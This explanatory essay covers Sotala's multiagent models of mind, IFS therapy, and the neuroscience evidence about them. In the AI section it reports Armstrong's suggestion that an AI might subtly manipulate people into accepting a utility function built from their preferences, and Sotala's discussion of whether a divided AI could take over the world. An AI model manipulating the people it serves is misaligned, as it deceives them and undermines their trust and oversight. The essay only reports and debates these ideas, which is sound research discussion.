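This is how the robot procrastinates. The planner's intention comes to mind in about one step in five, but something else replaces it before the robot acts. The planner may try one trick after another to get the robot started, without knowing that a manager is opposing it.

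The manager can do this without submitting an objection. Suppose an intention has six votes and everything else has four in total, which gives the intention a 0.216 chance of lasting three steps. If the manager adds five votes for any distraction, the intention's share falls from 6/10 to 6/15 and its chance to 0.064. This may seem to the robot like forgetfulness or lack of interest, and the self-narrator will describe it that way.

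Subagents can also become allies without knowing it. Suppose a curious subagent wants to poke the hot stove and the planner wants to cook dinner. If each has five votes, each intention has a 0.125 chance of lasting three steps. A manager trying to prevent burns may learn that supporting dinner keeps the robot's finger off the stove. If it adds ten votes for dinner, dinner's chance rises to about 0.42 and poking's falls to about 0.016.

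Managers and firefighters try to suppress the fear model, which doesn't always keep the robot safe. A manager may stop the robot from thinking about the protesters, so the robot can't plan for them. Sotala also describes a robot that runs away from the stove while making breakfast and calms itself by looking at pictures of naked robots. This triggers a second fear, of getting nothing done, which another firefighter suppresses with more pictures. Once the fear of the stove has faded, the first firefighter stops voting for pictures. The second fear then wins, and the robot rushes back to the stove, where the first fear returns.

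### Votes and vetoes

Wentworth's veto committee can't cycle between options like this, but it could under Sotala's rule. Suppose the pepperoni and mushroom members have equal votes, and someone offers to replace their pepperoni pizza with a mushroom one for a cent. The mushroom member votes for the swap, which has a 0.125 chance of lasting three steps. The reverse swap has the same chance, so someone who keeps making both offers will gradually take the committee's money. But Sotala's rule also lets a mind act even when part of it objects.

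In the discussion of *Why Subagents?*, one reader suggested that a majority or plurality of subagents probably decides what enters the workspace. The reader thought unanimity fit an unusually unified mind better than one with a lot of akrasia, the failure to do what one judges best. In reply, another commenter suggested counting only the subagents strong enough to block a decision.

Under Sotala's rule, the longer an intention must last, the smaller the minority that can usually stop it. If a fifth of the votes are against an intention, it has a 0.512 chance of lasting three steps but only about a 0.11 chance of lasting ten. Voting therefore works much like a veto for actions that need a long, steady intention, and a divided mind mostly does nothing.

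### Eric's three protectors

In Sotala's sense, behaving coherently means switching to a better strategy when you become aware of it. People often do this. If you tell someone that doing their chores in a different order would save time, they will probably change the order. Sotala wants to explain why a mind of subagents can do this in some cases but not others.

Sotala's main example is Eric, who grew up in a home where disagreeing was unsafe. Eric develops a protector (a manager or firefighter) that makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he promises too much and has no time for himself, but saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When this isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Eventually people stop asking him to do anything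 important.

The planner might have found a better solution, but it has no direct access to the protectors' goals, and they can overrule it. In Sotala's view, adding another protector is quicker than waiting for the planner, and most people end up with a few minor neuroses that they learn to work around. The result is worse for people who live under constant threat of punishment, or whose circumstances change so much that their old protectors no longer fit. One protector then sets off another until there is hardly any room left for planning.

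If Eric knows that he should sometimes refuse, his behaviour fails Sotala's test for coherence. It passes only if the test also counts the opinions of his protectors, who still think refusing is a terrible idea.

### Akrasia as disagreement

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala describes the competition as bidding instead of a lottery. Each subsystem bids for or against an action based on its estimate of how likely the action is to be best. The brain gives more weight to bids about important matters such as survival, so the process resembles an expected utility calculation. Suppose Eric's planner estimates a 90% chance that he should refuse a request, and its bid has a weight of 1. A protector estimates only a 20% chance that refusing is dangerous, but its bid has a weight of 10. The protector wins because its weighted bid is 2 and the planner's is 0.9.

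According to Sotala, people can change a habit if three conditions hold. Their mind as a whole must think it likely enough that the new behaviour is better. No heavily weighted subagent can be blocking the new behaviour because it believes the behaviour is probably bad. They must also have enough slack in their lives to try new behaviours. He concludes that akrasia is "subagent disagreement about what to do".

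On this account, someone who keeps checking their phone doesn't really know that it would be better to stop, because only some of their subagents believe it. The others have some reason to doubt it, since the person occasionally finds an excellent article and the phone reliably distracts them from unpleasant thoughts. Similarly, unhealthy food has tasted good every time, while the person has only read about the studies that provide evidence against it.

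The claim risks being true by definition if we judge whether someone's mind as a whole was convinced by whether they changed the habit. Hidden managers make the problem worse, because the model predicts that people often can't find the subagent responsible.

To test the claim, someone would have to measure the disagreement between subagents separately from the behaviour. Sotala's account does imply that changing a habit should be easier when the benefits are quick and certain, that stress should push people back into old habits, and that avoidance should fade once the memory behind it is no longer frightening. Evidence against the account would include finding that removing the fear didn't reduce avoidance, or that people often failed to do things that were safe, quickly rewarding and free of competing habits.

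The robot with the pictures is also a problem for Sotala's view that such failures express the system's overall judgment. The robot runs back and forth, which delays breakfast and leaves both fears in place, and none of its subagents wants that outcome. This seems more like a failure of coordination than a judgment.

### Settling the conflicts

Giving the planner all the votes wouldn't be a good solution. Minsky once kept himself awake while working on a problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. He explained this as one part of his mind, Work, using another, Anger, to stop a third, Sleep. If Work could switch off Sleep directly, people would soon wear themselves out, so Minsky thought evolution had removed such controls.

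In *Integrating disagreeing subagents*, another 2019 post, Sotala interprets existing techniques as ways to resolve these disagreements. Much of his advice elsewhere in the sequence amounts to letting the subagents update their beliefs. When a painful memory enters the workspace in detail, other subsystems can re-examine it. They may find that an adult can handle what a child couldn't, and the protectors can then relax. Talking to a trusted friend can have the same effect. If the memory is shameful, the fact that the friend hears it and doesn't leave is evidence that the danger has passed.

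In IFS, one person can play both roles. They picture a subagent as a separate figure, such as a talking fox, so that they can listen to its fears without mistaking those fears for their own thoughts. IFS calls this unblending. Sotala thinks people have to unblend from every subagent with strong feelings about the issue, or one of those subagents will keep interrupting.

Changing a habit takes more practice. Someone who wants to stop checking their phone may spend weeks learning to notice the urge. They can then try something else, such as smiling and paying attention to pleasant sensations, until experience gives the new habit more weight than the old one. Sotala thinks meditation also helps, by making people better at noticing their inner conflicts.

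But some conflicts persist because resolving them would be risky. If a community punishes people for a belief, a subagent may protect the person by keeping that belief out of consciousness. Sotala therefore thinks people also need company in which they can safely change their minds.

### What an AI would have to learn

Sotala told a reader that a person's values depend on many inconsistent models, which belong to subagents with different priorities. In his view, most of these models predict whether an experience will resemble ones the person already classifies as good or bad. Other knowledge is a means to the good experiences. For example, someone who values feeling loved might use what they know about people to get into situations where they feel that way.

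Personal ethics is then a search for principles that all of a person's subagents can broadly accept. Fear or sexual arousal can give some subagents much more power for a while, and shared principles stop them from using that power to do things the others will soon reverse. Sotala sees ethics between people as a similar negotiation about particular problems. He doubts that ranking whole worlds from better to worse is useful, and compares it to asking whether a hammer is better than a saw.

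This makes it harder to teach an AI what a person wants. moridinamael (2021), in *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, likewise assumes that what looks like one person's choice is a consensus among subagents. An AI that observes only choices would have trouble telling a lasting consensus from a temporary balance of power. If it watched Eric, it might conclude that he likes doing favours, or that he likes being alone.

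Wentworth's bet about brain scans concerns an AI that would calculate someone's preferences from their connectome, the complete map of connections between their neurons. He expects the result to look more like several optimizers negotiating over different utility functions than like a single optimizer, though he suspects neither picture is complete. He could lose this bet even if Sotala's psychology is broadly right, because many subagents might really be the same kind of program acting on contradictory beliefs or goals. Sotala found this plausible but said he didn't know how to test it.

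Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2019 a way for an AI to combine a person's conflicting preferences into one utility function. Behaviour alone can't determine what someone prefers, even for an observer who favours simple explanations, so he also wants to look at the person's mental models. He starts with partial preferences, which compare imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. The AI would find these by asking short hypothetical questions, since longer ones might create new preferences. It would group similar preferences, extend them to cover all situations, and add them up, weighted by strength.

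Preferences about preferences would change the weights. Suppose someone's wish to check their phone has a weight of 3 and their wish to let their mind wander has a weight of 2. If a wish to be less distracted halves the first weight to 1.5, the wish to let their mind wander becomes the stronger of the two. Armstrong expects that adding preferences together will often produce compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play aggressive games online.

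Armstrong doesn't think people already have such a function. He wants one because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of preferences when an AI modifies itself. One reader objected that no one knows how to extend a preference for happy conscious minds to every physical system, because we can't tell which systems contain such minds. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this, but said the problem belonged to an earlier stage, where the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to.

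He also expects people to reject whatever an AI tells them they really want. He suggested involving them in the process, and perhaps having the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting the result if it is safe. Another reader pointed out that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. Sotala thinks of ethics as a continuing negotiation, so a further difficulty is that a utility function built at one moment could lock in the balance of power among the subagents at that moment. Armstrong considered averaging over a longer period but warned that this would leave more room for manipulation and drift.

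### An AI made of subagents

In a December 2023 post, the last entry in the index of *Multiagent Models of Mind*, Sotala responds to the argument that any sufficiently complex system has too much internal conflict to pursue a single goal, so people should worry less about one AI taking over the world. He agrees that conflict is a problem. For example, one subsystem might become obsessed with theoretical details of nanotechnology. If the other subsystems can't change how the AI sets its priorities, the obsession will continue, but if they can, each subsystem has a reason to take control of the priorities and keep it.

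Still, people and organizations often act as if they had unified goals. Sotala thinks trauma makes people less unified and that therapy and some kinds of meditation make them more unified. A designer could build similar mechanisms into an AI. Some human inconsistency may have evolved because it helps people hide traits that others would punish, and an AI trained for a single goal might have no such need. Sotala concluded that the first superintelligent AI would probably be too divided to take over the world, but that one would eventually succeed if enough developers kept trying.

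A reader suggested that enough training might merge an AI's subagents into one. Sotala expected training to remove outright contradictions but not the subagents, because specialized subsystems are more efficient and no central processor could handle everything a large mind remembers. But these reasons don't rule out the kind of merger Wentworth and Lorell describe, since specialized subsystems can all serve one utility function. The reader's example was a central planner that sets the goals and gives the other parts tasks too small to require long-term goals of their own.

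## Evidence from brain experiments and psychotherapy

Sotala took the robot's workspace from *Consciousness and the Brain*, a 2014 book by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. In Dehaene's theory, many brain systems work at once without our awareness, and we become conscious of something when the workspace broadcasts it to all of them. When a sudden noise interrupts your thoughts, a system that monitors sounds has put the noise into the workspace, replacing what was there.

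### Seeing a digit or missing it

Much of the evidence comes from masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that people don't see the first. In a 2007 experiment, Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then showed letters around the same spot between 16 and 100 milliseconds after the digit. Participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and how well they had seen it, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

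People mostly missed the digit when the letters came quickly and mostly saw it once the interval passed about 50 milliseconds. For the first quarter of a second, visual areas processed the digit whether or not people saw it. After about 270 milliseconds, activity spread across frontal, parietal and temporal areas. As the interval between digit and letters lengthened, this late activity rose sharply at about the same point as people's reports of seeing the digit. Dehaene calls the sudden spread ignition.

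The result supports Sotala's claims that brain systems do a lot of work unconsciously and that some information then becomes widely available. But the systems that process an unseen digit don't need goals to do it. Sotala added the idea that the systems competing for the workspace have different goals.

### The 2025 test of the workspace

A consortium called Cogitate later tested the theory against integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the brain, whereas Dehaene's theory gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. Supporters of both theories helped design the test, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in advance as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal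 workspace*.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The consortium used brain scans, magnetic recordings and electrodes inside the skull. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) explains that the consortium used each technique on a separate group of people, so a quirk of one group or technique was less likely to decide the outcome.

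| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Partly confirmed; some details were missing |
| Workspace | Ignition happens again when the picture disappears | Mostly absent |
| Workspace | Frontal and visual areas synchronize | Confirmed |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back respond for as long as the picture lasts | Confirmed |
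| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronized with each other | Not found |

A person's experience changes when a picture vanishes, so the workspace should update with a second ignition. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that weak instruments can't explain its absence, because other areas responded clearly when the picture disappeared and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared.

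The consortium declined to declare a winner, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a failed prediction counts against a research programme without refuting it. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. A plausible defence of the theory is that participants had no reason to attend to the moment a picture vanished, so the change may never have reached the workspace. But having to add this defence after the fact means the theory has lost some support. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

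These results matter less for Sotala's model than for Dehaene's. Sotala's model needs a shared channel with limited capacity, which could lie outside the prefrontal cortex or work without a second ignition. For the same reason, results that fully supported Dehaene would have been little evidence for subagents.

### Competing for the body

Sotala's account of bidding comes from research on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Different brain systems may bid for actions that the body can't perform together. In the model Sotala takes from Peter Redgrave, John McHaffie and their colleagues, the basal ganglia keep most possible actions inhibited. When bids conflict, signals loop back from the basal ganglia and weaken the leading bid's competitors. This increases its lead, until one action is dominant enough to be carried out.

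In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala imagines someone eating in a Jurassic Park restaurant when two velociraptors burst in. Until then, the hunger system has had the strongest bid, and its success has inhibited the threat system. This inhibition is why people don't keep fleeing in the middle of dinner. Seeing the velociraptors strengthens the threat system's bid. The basal ganglia begin to inhibit eating and stop inhibiting flight, and the diner runs.

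Neuroscientists still widely associate the basal ganglia with choosing actions, but they disagree about what the structures contribute. In 2017, David Thura and Paul Cisek recorded brain activity in monkeys choosing between two targets while the evidence for each kept changing. Activity in the motor areas of the cortex followed the evidence. Activity in the basal ganglia didn't favour either target until the monkey was committing to one, though it reflected a growing urgency to decide. On this account, the cortex does most of the choosing and the basal ganglia help determine when to stop deliberating. Sotala could move the auction to the cortex without changing much else.

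Research on habits gives mixed evidence on whether the bidders have goals. Redgrave and colleagues (2010) distinguished goal-directed control, which chooses actions by the value of their expected results, from habitual control, in which a cue triggers a response. Long training, predictable tasks and stress favour habit. Rewarding the first response after a set time also favours habit, because extra responses earn nothing. Behaviour stays goal-directed for longer when rewards depend on the number of responses, such as one reward for every ten.

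Psychologists can tell habits from goal-directed actions by making the reward unattractive. Christopher Adams showed in 1982 that a rat with a little training presses a lever less once the food it earns has been paired with illness, whereas a rat with much more training keeps pressing. The second rat's habit competes for control of its body but doesn't adjust when the food loses its value, so it is a separate process without much of a goal. Sotala still calls an old habit a subagent, but warns that this is a drastic simplification. The effect of long training is also hard to reproduce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

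### Willpower without subagents

Alexander described the mind as two subagents in 2010, but in *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021) he rejected subagents as an explanation of willpower. He complained that reconciling subagents works better in therapy books than in real life, and questioned whether childhood trauma could explain why his own subagents were so averse to washing dishes.

Alexander's alternative has three processes. One favours staying still unless there is a reason to move, another favours whatever has brought the most reward in the past, and a third consciously works out what would be best. All three send evidence to the basal ganglia, which weigh it much as the brain weighs ambiguous sights and sounds. In this model, someone fails to do their homework because the conscious case for it is weaker than the combined case for playing computer games and for staying put.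 He thinks this also explains why some alcoholics stop drinking only after a disaster. Past reward makes the case for drinking abnormally strong, so the conscious case against it has to become overwhelming.

He suggests that dopamine represents the strength of the evidence. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, which would make conscious reasons more convincing and help people study. Antipsychotic drugs reduce dopamine's effects, and patients on very high doses may sit motionless, without eating or shifting position to avoid pressure sores. These observations fit his theory, but they also fit Sotala's if dopamine sets the strength of a bid.

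Sotala replied that he wasn't sure the two models differed in substance. In both, several systems compete through the basal ganglia, and the result depends on how strongly each one supports its action. Another reader added that a market can carry out Bayesian reasoning, so describing the brain as an auction doesn't rule out describing it as an inference engine.

Two bettors and a single Bayesian reasoner can produce the same numbers, so someone who saw only the numbers couldn't tell which had produced them. Suppose two bettors each have half the money. One thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and the other thinks there is a 40% chance. Each stakes that share of their money on rain and the rest on no rain, so their bets on rain are 40% and 20% of all the money. If it rains, they split the whole pot in proportion to those bets, and end up with two thirds and one third. A single Bayesian who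 began by giving each forecaster a 50% chance of being right would, after seeing rain, give them chances of two thirds and one third.

Sotala's reply also covers protectors, treating them as systems whose bids carry especially heavy weight. It doesn't address Alexander's doubt that childhood trauma causes something like an aversion to washing dishes. Alexander's three processes explain that aversion easily, since they are the same in everyone and need no history of painful events. They explain less easily someone like Eric, who keeps saying yes because saying no feels unsafe, even though agreeing uses up his time and energy. Alexander would have to say that agreeing was rewarding in the past because it kept Eric safe, and the two accounts would then be very similar again.

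### Trials of Internal Family Systems

Sotala based his account of protectors and exiles mainly on IFS and his own experience of it. He and several people he knew had found the therapy useful for emotional problems. But he warned in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for it beyond a few pilot and proof-of-concept studies.

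One of those was a trial that Nancy Shadick and colleagues published in 2013. They randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of IFS or an education programme by post. At the end, the 39 people in the IFS group reported better physical function than the 40 in the education group, and less overall pain, by about 15 points on a 100-point scale. A year later they still had less joint pain and fewer symptoms of depression, and were more compassionate towards themselves. The trial found no lasting benefit for anxiety or disease activity, which rheumatologists assessed without knowing who had received the therapy.

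So the benefits appeared in patients' self-reports. Such benefits matter to someone in pain, but the patients knew which treatment they were getting, and one group had months of contact with therapists while the other got mail, so any decent therapy might have done as well.

In 2017, Shelley Haddock and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison, randomly assigning 37 female college students with depression to IFS or to an established treatment, either cognitive behavioural therapy or interpersonal therapy. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. But with about 18 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least nearly a standard deviation, which would be very large for a difference between two therapies. The result is therefore compatible with IFS being somewhat better or somewhat worse than the established treatments.

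Studies of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have also been small. In 2021, Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues reported that 92% of the patients they assessed a month after IFS no longer met the criteria for PTSD, but their study began with only 17 people and had no comparison group. In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025) gave ten adults with both PTSD and substance use problems 12 weekly group sessions and six individual ones. This study also had no comparison group, because it was meant to test whether patients would accept the treatment and whether a clinic could deliver it. People often seek therapy when they are at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway, so studies like these can't show how much of the change came from IFS.

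In *Book Review: The Others Within Us*, Alexander describes IFS as one of a steady stream of new therapies that do brilliantly in their first few small studies, usually while the founder and first enthusiastic trainees are still closely involved. The evidence up to 2026 gives reason to run larger trials of IFS, but little reason to prefer it to other treatments.

Even a large, successful trial wouldn't show that parts exist. A client in IFS gets a sympathetic listener, expects to improve, faces painful memories in safety and practises being less harsh with themselves. Each of these could help whether or not the mind contains parts. Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder*, looked for the therapy's mechanism in 30 patients, focusing on compassion, self-judgment and shame. To learn whether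 the parts matter, researchers would have to compare IFS with a version that leaves out the talk of parts but keeps the therapists, hours and memories the same.

Clients report meeting their parts, sometimes vividly. But pjeby, a LessWrong commenter who coaches people on changing their behaviour, has observed that people can make almost any model of the mind seem true by thinking and acting as if it were. Clients will therefore probably find a manager part if their therapist asks to speak to one.

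### Rewriting a memory

Sotala takes his explanation of why IFS works from *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a 2012 book by the therapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley. They argue that an old emotional lesson can change permanently if a person recalls it vividly and, at the same time, experiences something that contradicts it. For Eric, that might mean recalling how dangerous it once felt to refuse while also remembering a friend who took a refusal well. In theory, recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, and new information can alter it while the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. Ordinary practice only builds a new habit that has to keep overriding the old one.

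The classic evidence comes from a 2000 experiment in which Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. They later played the tone and injected the amygdala, a region important for fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. Afterwards, the rats showed much less fear of the tone. When the experimenters gave the drug without playing the tone first, the fear remained, which suggests that recalling the memory had made it vulnerable to the drug.

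Two experiments seemed to extend this to people. Merel Kindt and colleagues reported in 2009 that propranolol, a common blood pressure drug, removed a learned fear response when people took it before a reminder. The participants still knew which picture had come with a shock, but it no longer made them startle more. This is close to the effect Sotala's argument needs, since his clients and characters often know they are safe but still feel afraid. In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues got a similar result without a drug. They reminded people of the fear, waited ten minutes and then showed the frightening image repeatedly with no shock. The fear didn't return the next day, but it did return in people who had waited six hours or had no reminder.

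Neither finding has proved reliable. Kindt's own group reported in 2014 that propranolol had failed to reduce fear in another experiment. In 2020, Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues repeated Schiller's procedure, following a plan a journal had approved beforehand, and found no lasting reduction in fear. They also reanalyzed the original data and found that the result depended on which participants were excluded.

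Supporters can answer that the conditions for making a memory unstable are delicate and that the failed experiments may have missed them. That could be right, but it makes the theory hard to use as an explanation of therapy, where no one can check whether a memory became unstable. People sometimes lose an old fear after facing it, perhaps because they have learned something new while the old memory remains. Even if reconsolidation does explain the change, it changes a memory, which needn't belong to a subagent.

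### Parts or rules

The main objection pjeby raised to Sotala was that reinforcement explains what is attributed to exiles, managers and firefighters without any parts. Some experiences are so painful that we never want to risk them again, so anything that keeps them out of mind brings relief, and the relief reinforces it. One person learns to deny the pain or distract themselves from it, while another resolves to be so perfect that nobody will ever reject them. pjeby also argued that explaining a person by smaller agents explains very little, because it leaves agency as mysterious as before.

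pjeby proposed instead that everyone has a few built-in responses, such as punishing, protesting and signalling distress, and learns rules for when to use them. An inner critic is then the ordinary machinery for criticizing people, aimed at oneself. You can often weaken such a voice by imagining it as squeaky or seductive while the words stay the same, which would be odd if an agent really wanted to criticize you. The theory also predicts that therapy can change what triggers the response but can't abolish the response or teach it a new job. IFS, by contrast, expects a part to take on a new role once it has healed.

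The choice of theory affects what a therapist looks for. pjeby used to get very stressed about serious projects, and practising self-compassion didn't help. The cause seemed to be a memory of an angry mother who believed that anyone who cared about a task would be stressed about it. pjeby imagined her instead asking for an hour's work a day and checking on progress, and reported that the stress went away. Negotiating with a stressed part might never have uncovered the mother's belief. This evidence is one person's account of their own method, much like Sotala's account of IFS.

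Sotala agreed with much of this. He answered that his robot's subagents were only learning systems that repeat what works, not little people. He calls any set of rules an agent if it is useful to describe it as having goals, so even a thermostat qualifies. He compared the mind to a parliament, which makes decisions as a single body but whose votes are easier to predict if you know what its members want. He also considered the names "manager" and "firefighter" useful, because a manager dreads the loss of control that a firefighter will accept to stop the pain. pjeby replied that immediate relief often reinforces behaviour with bad long-term results, so this conflict doesn't require two agents either. pjeby added that someone who thinks of a thermostat as wanting a warm house will be puzzled when a teapot under the sensor turns the heating off.

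Under Sotala's definition, evidence for separate processes is almost automatically evidence for subagents. But the definition then applies to far too much, which is the same weakness one reader found in Wentworth's theorem. Sotala's defence of IFS also became less certain during the exchange. He said that he had never experienced his parts as very humanlike and may have been working directly on memories all along.

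Schwartz, the founder of IFS, makes the stronger claim that people are born with sub-personalities, which trauma later forces into destructive roles (interview with Kseib, *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, 2021). Sotala rejected that view in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), where he described parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, under a mixture of innate and learned rules.

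Sotala gives the example of a client with a "confuser" part that distracts them from unpleasant thoughts. The client once happened to become confused while feeling uncomfortable, and the discomfort faded, so their brain learned to produce confusion whenever similar discomfort arose. If this first happened at the age of six, the brain may have stored other feelings and ways of thinking from that moment along with it, so in a sense the client really is talking to a six-year-old part. He still thinks the therapy works better if the client treats the part as a real child, because being cared for now becomes linked to the memory of not being cared for as a child.

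The confuser is almost exactly the kind of learned avoidance that pjeby described. To show that it had a goal in a stronger sense, a researcher would have to find it changing tactics when confusion stopped relieving the discomfort. A part that wanted relief might switch at once to another method it had reason to expect would work. A learned response would keep producing confusion until enough failures had weakened it, as the overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever.
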